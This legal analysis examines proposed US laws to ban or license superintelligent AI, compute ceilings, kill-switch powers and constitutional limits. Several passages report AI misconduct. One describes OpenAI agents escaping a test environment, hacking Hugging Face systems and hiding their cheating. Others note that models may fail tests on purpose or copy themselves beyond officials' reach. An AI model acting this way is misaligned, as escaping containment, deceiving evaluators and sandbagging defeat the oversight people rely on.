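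Reason's main objection is that the September bill would outlaw products now on sale. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason's reading looks right, because a defendant could not easily argue that Congress meant only future systems when the sponsors had described current ones in the same words. Casar answered a related worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A developer could also keep a model by removing the listed ability, but removing the ability to speed up AI research would probably also damage the model's ability to write code.

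Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because its ban is permanent and covers only the United States, which he thinks would guarantee that the country falls behind. He also thinks the bill is naive about how hard AI is to benchmark, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He still wants the AI agency he urged the Senate to create in 2023, and could accept a pause of several years. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Aguirre's version would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems.

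If no developer could meet Aguirre's test, development would halt as it would under a permanent ban. But a developer could end its own halt by producing evidence that it meets the test, and could challenge a refusal in court, whereas a permanent ban would last until Congress repealed it.

Others object to the timing. Some in the technology industry told Casar that they would not accept a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The bill directs the government to seek agreements against superintelligence abroad but would not wait for them. Casar replied that leaving safety to companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Senator Bernie Sanders's office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause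 development if it outran their safeguards, and accused them of taking no meaningful steps to back up those promises. A few employees of OpenAI and rival laboratories have endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

Sanders and Casar compare their bill's 20-year maximum sentence with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the Atomic Energy Act is harsher. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly takes part in making an atomic weapon outside the government's program has faced 25 years to life in prison. The structures of the two laws are a better comparison.

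In 1946 Congress made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies under two rules that are still in force. First, nobody outside the government's program may make or possess an atomic weapon, and no agency can license them to. Second, building, owning or running a nuclear reactor without a license is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and a separate set of licenses covers the fuel. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same two tiers and would treat superintelligence like atomic weapons and advanced AI like reactors.

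The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, must refuse a license if it believes that granting one would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. A commercial license lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. Anyone whose interests the decision may affect can request a hearing, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court of appeals.

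The traditional procedure for licensing a reactor has two steps, a construction permit and later an operating license. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), labor unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit because the regulator had not yet made its final safety finding. The Supreme Court upheld the permit. The company still had to prove that the reactor was safe before running it, and had spent its money knowing it might fail to do so. An AI department could likewise approve a training plan without promising to approve the model.

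Courts have given nuclear regulators a lot of freedom. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington called the regulatory scheme "virtually unique" in giving the agency so much responsibility with so little detailed instruction, but did not object to it. This deference is the best evidence that an American court would accept a statute that makes a whole technology illegal until an official approves it.

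The nuclear analogy fails in several places. A reactor needs enriched uranium, which is rare, hard to make and detectable with instruments, whereas a training run needs chips, electricity and data, which companies buy for many other purposes. Ordinary reactor fuel is also about 5% enriched and cannot explode like a bomb, so a regulator can license reactors without licensing weapons. With AI, one training run can produce both a useful assistant and a dangerous capability, and the developer may not know what it has produced until the run is over.

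When Congress opened nuclear power to business in 1954, there was no private industry to close down, and companies received permission for something they had never been allowed to do. An AI licensing law would instead require existing businesses, with investors and customers, to get permission, so they would have stronger claims to a hearing and to compensation. The 1954 Act also keeps nuclear design information secret by law. A similar rule for a model's weights or code would invite a free speech challenge.

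A president could not use the Atomic Energy Act itself against a training run, because its licenses cover nuclear material and the plants that make or use it. A data center is neither, even if it buys power from a reactor.

### Emergency shutdown and the European alternative

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

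These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could issue an emergency order to throttle it, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights. Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

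The bill has sponsors from both parties and the support of several AI safety groups, so it may have better prospects than the Sanders–Casar bill. It would not support the example halt, because the power is for use against a particular system that has become dangerous. The department would be stretching that power badly if it sent the same order to every developer because large training runs are risky in general, and the Supreme Court has rejected that kind of stretch several times. The revenue test would also miss a laboratory that sold nothing and spent its investors' money on one enormous run. The bill could still complement a ceiling by letting the department act against a dangerous model trained with less computing.

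The European Union already has a comparable power. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can change that threshold. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. This power covers only the European market, so a developer that withdraws a model there can still train it and its successor in the United States.

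### What a halt statute needs to survive in court

Challengers defeated Trump's tariffs by showing that Congress had not clearly granted the power he used. Congress can prevent that argument against a halt statute by naming the activity to be halted. The statute should state that it covers AI training inside the United States and American companies with no foreign connection, and that the power to prohibit includes stopping a training run already under way. The word "regulate", which the government relied on in the tariff case, would not be enough. With explicit text, the major questions doctrine would pose little obstacle, because courts use it to interpret unclear statutes and it does not limit what Congress may do with clear ones.

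The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress may not let officials make binding rules without an "intelligible principle" to guide them. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, decided that year, Congress had let President Roosevelt ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, but had not said when he should do so. A law that let a secretary ban training runs at will would have the same defect.

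The current test comes from *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and poor customers, schools and libraries, and the challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum on the payments. The Court upheld the fund 6–3 without requiring a numerical limit. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The Court found both in the statute, which lets the agency raise only what is "sufficient" for listed purposes.

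A mandate to write rules for the "safe and secure" development of AI, the wording in the sponsors' summary, would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, because the Court has upheld standards as loose as "the public interest". But the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it delegates more power, and the power to close an industry is very large. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Consumers' Research*, would require much more from Congress. Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority, but his concurrence raised concerns about broad grants of power to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely fire, and Congress could avoid that problem by giving the power to a cabinet department.

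Criminal penalties make a clear standard more important. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court considered a law that let the attorney general temporarily outlaw a new drug when that was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's rules create crimes, because this law was specific enough either way. The attorney general had to consider the drug's history of abuse and its danger to health, give 30 days' notice, and let the ban lapse after about a year unless the government completed the full procedure. Congress could put similar limits on a power to lower a compute ceiling. It could also write the ceiling itself into the statute, which would avoid the question for that number because Congress would not be delegating the choice.

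Whether due process requires a hearing depends on whether the government is making a general rule or deciding about one company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without first hearing each owner. When a rule covers a great many people, they protect themselves through politics. A ceiling that binds everyone in the country therefore needs no hearing, but a licensing decision does, because the department would be judging a named developer on facts about its own model.

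An applicant's protection depends on whether the law says the department "shall" or "may" grant licenses. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a constitutional right to a hearing over a government benefit only with a legitimate claim to it under the law. If the department "shall" license any developer that meets listed conditions, an applicant who meets them has such a claim. If it "may" grant licenses at its discretion, the claim is much weaker. Writing "may" and leaving out the conditions would remove the standard that protects the whole law from a nondelegation challenge, though it would help the department against one applicant and will appeal to legislators who want a strict halt.

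For applicants with a claim, courts follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra procedure against the government's burden. Few companies can afford to train above 10^26 operations, so full hearings would cost the government little compared with what each refusal would cost a developer. The Administrative Procedure Act already requires agencies to give reasons for most refusals. Before revoking a license, an agency must also warn the holder and give it a chance to comply, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires otherwise. The Ralls case on the Chinese-owned wind farms suggests that an applicant must at least see the unclassified evidence. The statute should also cover applications that the department never answers, since failing to answer amounts to a refusal without reasons that a court could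 review.

Emergency orders take effect before a hearing, which the Supreme Court has allowed if the hearing comes soon. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and officials had to answer within five days. Two years earlier, in *Barry v. Barchi*, the Court had accepted New York's immediate suspension of a horse trainer after a drug test on one of his horses, but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. AI regulators would also need to act first, because a large data center could take a training run past the ceiling before a judge had reviewed the case.

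Congress can also decide which court hears the challenges. Sending every case to a single appeals court with power to uphold or cancel a rule for everyone would avoid the injunctions protecting only the company that sued, which *Trump v. CASA* could produce. During the Second World War, Congress went further by sending all challenges to price controls to one special court and forbidding judges to suspend the controls while cases were pending. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Boston meat dealers who had not used that procedure and wanted to challenge the prices at their trial. The war heavily influenced that decision, so copying the whole scheme in a peacetime law would be risky. After *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), Congress must also say so explicitly in the statute if it wants to stop defendants from disputing an agency's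 reading of the law when the agency or a private party takes them to court.

Finally, a severability clause directs courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. Courts usually do so anyway, but the winning party may not get what it wanted. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make automated political calls showed that the ban on such calls unconstitutionally favored people collecting government debts. The Court removed the exception for debt collectors and left the ban, so the consultants still could not make the calls. A similar problem would arise if a court struck down a halt statute's licensing rules but not its ceiling. Unless the statute specified what should happen, the court would have to guess whether Congress wanted a ban with no licenses or no ban at all.

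### The example halt as a statute

A statute that enacted the example halt and followed these cases could have eight provisions.

1. No person in the United States may start or continue a training run that takes a model's cumulative total, earlier models included, above 10^26 operations. The rule applies whoever owns the chips, whether or not anyone will sell the model, and without a foreign party or a declared emergency.
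2. The secretary may lower the ceiling, but never below 10^25, after public comment and a published finding that better methods now produce equally dangerous models with less computing. Only Congress may raise it.
3. After two years the secretary shall accept applications to exceed the ceiling, and shall grant one if the developer proves at a hearing that it can keep the model under human control and that independent inspectors can stop the run. The secretary must give written reasons for a refusal. If there is no decision within 180 days, the applicant may appeal as though the secretary had refused.
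4. Developers must report planned runs above 10^25 operations 30 days ahead, and cloud providers must keep records of large customers. Inspectors may enter data centers with a warrant, which the Supreme Court required for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).
5. The secretary may stop a particular run at once, even below the ceiling, on a written finding of imminent danger. The department must rule on any objection within five days, and the order lapses after 30 days unless the department has held a full hearing.
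6. Knowingly exceeding the ceiling is a crime with a maximum of 20 years in prison. The government may also seek daily fines and an injunction. A provider that cuts off a customer to comply owes no damages.
7. The federal appeals court in Washington hears all challenges to the secretary's rules and orders, and must decide them within 180 days. The ceiling stays in force meanwhile. Defendants in criminal cases may still dispute the count of operations and raise constitutional defenses.
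8. If a court strikes down the licensing provision, the ceiling remains without licenses. If it strikes down a reduction by the secretary, the ceiling returns to 10^26.

The first provision and the criminal penalty in the sixth are enough to create the example halt. The crime requires knowledge, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill also punishes recklessness. The knowledge requirement makes prosecution only slightly harder, because developers keep logs of a run's computing, and it protects an engineer who trusted a wrong figure from a colleague.

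The outline has no expiry date. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a similar date might win votes for a halt from members who share Marcus's objection to permanence. But every developer could then prepare for that date, as they can for the Defense Production Act's lapses. If Congress had to include an expiry date to pass the law, it could at least keep the fourth provision's reporting duties in force after that date, so that officials could see who was preparing to train.

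## Vagueness: the bill's definition of superintelligence as a crime

The Sanders–Casar bill defines most of its crimes by what an AI system can do, whereas the example halt defines its crime by a number, 10^26 operations. People who build or keep a system that fits the bill's description would face up to 20 years in prison. A defendant would almost certainly argue that the description is void for vagueness, meaning it is so unclear that punishing anyone under it would violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

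### The definition, word by word

In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". "Human" could mean an average adult, an expert in the field or the best person alive. Models on sale in 2026 beat the average adult at law exams, translation, programming and many other desk tasks, but do less well against the best specialist in each field. Sanders and Casar did not specify how many domains or tasks make a "broad range". A system could cover a broad range of tasks more easily than a broad range of domains, since programming alone contains thousands of tasks.

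The word "match" may matter most, because it extends the ban to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In common usage, as Roll Call explains it, AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass it. The sponsors have not described the threshold consistently. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence". The text introduced on September 23, in Stan's paraphrase, covers a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks. Only an enacted text would bind anyone. "Most" is clearer than "a broad range", but a court would still need a list of domains to decide whether a system meets that threshold.

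The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further or connect it to other software, and either step may add abilities. "Easily" could refer to cost, time or skill. A modification that takes an OpenAI engineer an afternoon may be impossible for a hospital that has downloaded the same model.

A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Nobody can test this ability directly, and it depends on what the system can access, such as bank accounts, weapons or human helpers. "Undermining" is also broad, since a program that mass-produces convincing lies about an election arguably undermines the government without disempowering humanity.

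The bill separately bans any system with a "precursor" trait. Some of the listed traits are common in ordinary software. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook built in 2019, learned to bluff professional players using less than $150 of computing, so it can deceive humans. An AI assistant that rewrites its own instructions after a mistake modifies its own functions. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary presents that ability as a warning sign, though the bill makes it a ground for a ban.

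### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids, a requirement courts call fair notice. It must also guide police, prosecutors and juries well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A law that fails either test is void.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that let police arrest people who were loitering or wandering the streets and did not produce "credible and reliable" identification. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who often walked at night, about 15 times in under two years. The Court found the law vague because it left each officer to decide what was credible and reliable. It called guidance for enforcement the more important of the vagueness doctrine's two requirements.

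A prosecutor deciding whether a model matches people across a broad range of domains would have about as much freedom as those officers. The bill would expose most leading laboratories to prosecution at once, so the attorney general could choose which one to charge. That choice could well be political, since a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

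In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a law that set a 15-year minimum sentence for repeat offenders caught with guns. The clause counted earlier crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, rather than look at what the offender had done, and guess whether it was risky enough. The Court had tried four times since 2007 to make the clause workable. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion added that a phrase like "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when a jury applies it to real conduct. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the reasoning, by five votes to four, to a similar phrase in immigration law that the government had used to order a permanent resident's deportation over two burglaries.

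These two cases threaten some parts of the bill more than others. If inspectors have tested a model, a jury can weigh the results, and an imprecise standard may survive. But the bill describes a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A jury applying those words would have to imagine a future system and guess how likely the trait was to lead to it. The phrase "can easily be modified" would require a similar guess. This inquiry is much like the one the Court rejected in *Johnson*.

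### Would GPT-6 Astra have been a crime?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day the sponsors announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI broke no law, because a bill has no legal force until it is enacted. But suppose the bill had taken effect on January 1, 2026.

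Prosecutors would cite Brockman's remark, but its value as evidence depends on what AGI means. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, Brockman came close to admitting the crime in the introduced text. Roll Call describes a usage in which AGI only equals human reasoning, which would satisfy "match or exceed" but not "beats". The defense would also argue that executives exaggerate on launch day and that Brockman said "could".

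Prosecutors would probably prefer the precursor trait of being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but argues that "automate" needs no adverb. The word "automate" still doesn't specify whether doing part of the research is enough.

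The starting date of the crime would be just as uncertain. The bill bans developing, possessing and deploying such a system, and it punishes recklessness, which in criminal law means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk. A laboratory that tells investors its next model will speed up AI research arguably takes that risk on the first day of training. A prosecutor could also choose the day the model gained the ability during training, the day internal tests revealed it, or the day of release. That choice might determine whether an engineer who left the company between those dates is guilty.

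If the bill became law after Astra's release, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would protect OpenAI from punishment for training the model, but not for keeping the weights. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possessing it, because he was still keeping it after the ban. OpenAI would therefore need a grace period to delete the model or remove the banned abilities.

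The example halt is much clearer. If Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, the crime would have begun about a tenth of the way through them, and OpenAI could have worked out that point in advance.

### Abilities that appear after training

Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have built it. In 2022, Google researchers raised an existing model's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 18% to 57% by prompting it to write out its reasoning before answering, without changing its weights. Under a capability ban that set the limit at 50% on those problems, the same model would have gone from legal to illegal because of a new prompt, and everyone who kept a copy would have possessed a banned system.

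Safety testing can reveal the crime. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face began as a safety exercise. Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part while looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Hacking and deception are both on the bill's list. OpenAI already possessed the models when the exercise exposed this behavior, so its own test would have produced the evidence against it. A company that ran fewer tests would be harder to convict. A capability ban therefore needs a duty to test, or at least protection for developers who promptly report a discovery and secure or delete the model.

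### The government's replies

The government would first rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization, how to petition the United Nations peacefully. They argued that the federal ban on giving such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance" was vague. The Supreme Court held that their plan was plainly training, and that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for others. By that reasoning, a laboratory that advertises its models as automated AI researchers could not challenge the AI research trait on the ground that "deceive" is unclear. *Johnson* weakens this argument, since the Court struck down the repeat-offender clause even though it clearly covered some crimes. Lower courts still generally apply the 2010 rule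 when defendants challenge a law as applied to them.

The closest model for banning things that do not exist yet is the analog drug law of 1986. Chemists were altering illegal drugs faster than the government could list the new ones, so Congress also covered drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones in chemical structure and effect. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man convicted of selling "bath salts" argued that the law was vague unless prosecutors had to prove he knew the substance was an analog. The Supreme Court held that they must show he knew either that the drug was illegal or what features made it so. It said this requirement reduced any vagueness, and sent the case back because the jury instructions had left it out. The comparison helps Sanders and Casar only partly, because experts have no listed superintelligence to compare a new model with, as chemists do with drugs,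 and because the bill accepts recklessness in place of knowledge.

The government would also argue that the bill regulates expert companies. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that business regulations can be less precise because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), which arose after a truckload of chemicals exploded in the Holland Tunnel, it upheld a rule that made truckers carrying explosives avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Court saw nothing unfair in making a company that deliberately goes very close to a forbidden line bear the risk of crossing it. This reasoning fits the frontier laboratories fairly well, since they employ the people who design the tests, but the bill's bans on possession and funding could also apply to a graduate student with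 a downloaded model or a pension fund with shares in a laboratory. Expertise also helps less when the experts disagree, as they do about AGI. Courts are also stricter where a vague law may discourage speech, which would matter if weights or code count as speech.

Courts can also save a vague law by narrowing it. *Skilling v. United States* (2010) involved a fraud statute about depriving people of "honest services", a phrase that had caused decades of confusion. The Supreme Court limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks. A court could similarly limit the bill's crime to the six listed traits and treat "could lead to" as adding nothing. A prosecution of a leading laboratory over AI research would then have a fair chance of surviving a vagueness challenge. A prosecution based only on deception or self-modification would probably fail, unless the court narrowed those words as well.

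### Clearer ways to write the crime

**A compute ceiling** gives the best notice because it can be measured. Sanders's own data center bill contains both a measurable limit and a vague one. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers facilities that develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term with no measurable threshold, and also those with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

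Computing is only a rough measure of ability. If better methods tripled the value of computing every year, as Nesov guesses they did in 2026, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years. If the secretary could lower the ceiling only to 10^25, Congress would have to act again soon afterwards. A ceiling on training also misses gains from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. It would stop an enormous weather model that posed no danger, though that makes the rule too broad rather than too vague.

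**A named test battery** measures the danger more directly. The law, or an agency acting under it, would list the tests and the score that makes a model illegal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days, with "standardized and classified testing", according to the U.S. Senate text. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the bill's definition of superintelligence as combining long autonomous operation in open-ended settings, human-level performance across most domains, and the potential to self-modify to get around human control. This definition is hardly more precise than the Sanders–Casar one, but its vagueness does less harm because it directs what officials assess and does not define a crime.

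Tests work only on a model that exists, so a developer cannot use them before training. Regulators could require tests at intervals during the run and make it a crime to continue after a failing score. Regulators would also have to test models that a company never sells. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, argues for a bill to monitor how well AI systems conduct AI research, noting that the most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees.

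Developers can train models to stay just under the limit if the tests are published, but they lack notice of what is illegal if the tests are secret. A model might also fail on purpose, and OpenAI's agents had already hidden their cheating. Because scores vary between attempts, the law would need to set the number of attempts and the method for combining their scores.

**A knowledge requirement** protects people who could not have known that a model was dangerous, and courts treat it as a partial cure for vagueness. But it cannot supply a missing standard, because an executive may know every test result and still not know whether the results cover "a broad range of domains". It also gives laboratories a reason not to learn what their models can do. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), prosecutors can treat willful blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed there was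 a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. A laboratory that skipped a costly evaluation without suspecting what it would show might escape conviction.

**Advance rulings** would let a developer describe its plan and ask whether it is legal. The Justice Department offers them to companies under the law against bribing foreign officials, and must answer within 30 days of a complete request. These answers are useful because the company already knows whom it wants to pay and why. An AI developer does not know what its model will be able to do, so officials would either refuse to commit themselves or give an answer that the first surprising test result would invalidate. If the underlying standard stayed vague, officials would also have the same unguided discretion that the Court objected to in *Kolender*.

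**Imposing civil penalties before criminal ones** lowers the stakes of a mistake, and courts accept less precision when nobody faces prison, though they still require some notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's indecency findings because it had not warned the networks that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could break the rules. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whose vote decided *Dimaya*, would apply the same vagueness test to civil laws as to criminal ones. Fines may also fail to deter a rich developer, which might simply pay the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum of $365 million a year.

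The bill could instead make it a crime only to disobey a written order. Officials would order a named developer to stop a particular training run or secure a particular model, and the developer could hardly call that order vague. But officials can issue the order only once they know about the danger, and by then the system may have copied itself to computers they cannot find.

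## State and local bans: from a 1976 DNA research moratorium to AI laws

### The Cambridge moratorium

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some research using recombinant DNA, a new technique for cutting genes out of one organism and inserting them into another. Harvard planned a secure laboratory for the riskier experiments. Nobody had yet shown the research to be dangerous, but opponents, including some of the university's own biologists, feared that a new microbe would escape. After two crowded hearings the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as the activist group Science for the People reported in *Current Opinion* (1976). The moratorium covered only P3 and P4, the two strictest safety classes in guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued weeks earlier. Work in the lower classes continued at Harvard and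 MIT.

The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed a board of residents to study the danger. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (City of Cambridge, 1976) explained that he had left out biologists because the scientists were divided and few had an open mind. The board included a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor. It met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day (2026), and in December recommended letting the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones. The council agreed, nine to none, on February 7, 1977, and the moratorium ended after seven months.

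The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withdrawing grants, so they did not bind privately funded laboratories. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) bound everyone in the city. It replaced a temporary halt with a permanent ban on any experiment that the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 work with bacteria bred to survive poorly outside the laboratory, and it allowed other recombinant DNA work under supervision. It set a fine of $200 a day and let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules.

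Workers in one Harvard laboratory thought the pause had kept them from pursuing a discovery that University of California researchers made in the spring of 1977, according to Chira's Harvard Crimson article *Red Tape and DNA*. The longer-term effect on the city was small or even favorable. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold research permits in Cambridge, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis anywhere from the recombinant DNA technique.

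### The police power and the commerce power

Cambridge put the ordinance in the health chapter of its city code. The city was using the police power, a state's general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. The Constitution leaves this power with the states, which pass part of it on to their cities, and courts give it a wide scope. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a leading case that also came from Cambridge, the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a pastor who had refused the smallpox vaccination that the city's board of health required. The Court left it to legislators to choose between competing medical opinions.

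In *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, Berger (1978) applied the same reasoning to gene splicing. Berger, then an assistant attorney general of New York, noted that states had long used the police power to regulate experiments that might cause physical harm. He thought any legislature, including a city's, could ban the research altogether. Harvard and MIT complied with the Cambridge rules, so no court had to decide whether he was right.

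Congress has no police power, so a federal ban on training would rest on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to regulate activity inside one state if that activity and similar activity elsewhere together substantially affect the national market. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer exceeded his federal wheat quota and argued that much of the extra crop would never leave his farm. The Court ruled against him because many farmers growing their own wheat would together reduce market demand for wheat.

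*Gonzales v. Raich* extended that reasoning to a complete ban. Federal agents had destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson was growing for medical use, which California law allowed. The Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Congress had banned the national marijuana market and could rationally conclude that homegrown marijuana would leak into that market and make the ban harder to enforce. The government did not have to prove that Monson's own plants had done so.

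The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) applies *Raich* to AI because a model's users send data between servers and consume bandwidth and electricity. That argument is weaker for a company that trains a model in its own building and never lets a customer use it. The wheat case supports a better argument, that a company that builds its own model no longer needs to buy access to a rival's, and that the training run uses chips and power from national markets. The weights are also easier to move off-site than homegrown marijuana. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, a run that reaches the example halt's ceiling costs roughly $140 million in computing alone, so a court would hardly need to add up many such runs to find a substantial effect on commerce.

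Two Supreme Court decisions limiting the commerce power would not protect a developer from a national ban. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, which is not an economic activity. The government argued that gun crime raises insurance costs and that frightened students become less productive workers, but five justices thought this reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, because the power to regulate commerce does not include forcing people to engage in it, though the Court upheld the requirement as a tax.

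Congress should therefore write a halt as a ban on an economic activity. The example halt already does this, since it forbids companies from doing something expensive that they want to do and doesn't order anyone to buy anything. Requirements to report or to hire an auditor are also safe if they apply only to companies that choose to train large models. A ban on merely possessing weights, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, is closer to the gun possession ban that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lopez*, but *Raich* allows Congress to ban possession as part of a wider regulation of a market.

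Congress could reduce the risk further by limiting the crime to training runs that use chips, data or electricity from interstate commerce, which would still cover almost every developer. After *Lopez*, Congress added a similar condition to the gun law, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version.

The federal government would have to enforce the halt itself. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress cannot order state police to carry out a federal program. This is one reason shops in many states openly sell marijuana, which federal law still bans. A ban on giant training runs would depend less on local police, because federal inspectors could watch the few data centers large enough for such runs.

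### Could a state ban frontier training?

A state could pass the example halt for its own territory under its police power, which does not depend on these arguments about commerce. A developer could sue the state officials who enforce the law, probably relying on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has not acted.

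Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

The Supreme Court narrowed these challenges in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs confined in spaces too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa house their pigs. All nine justices rejected the producers' main argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

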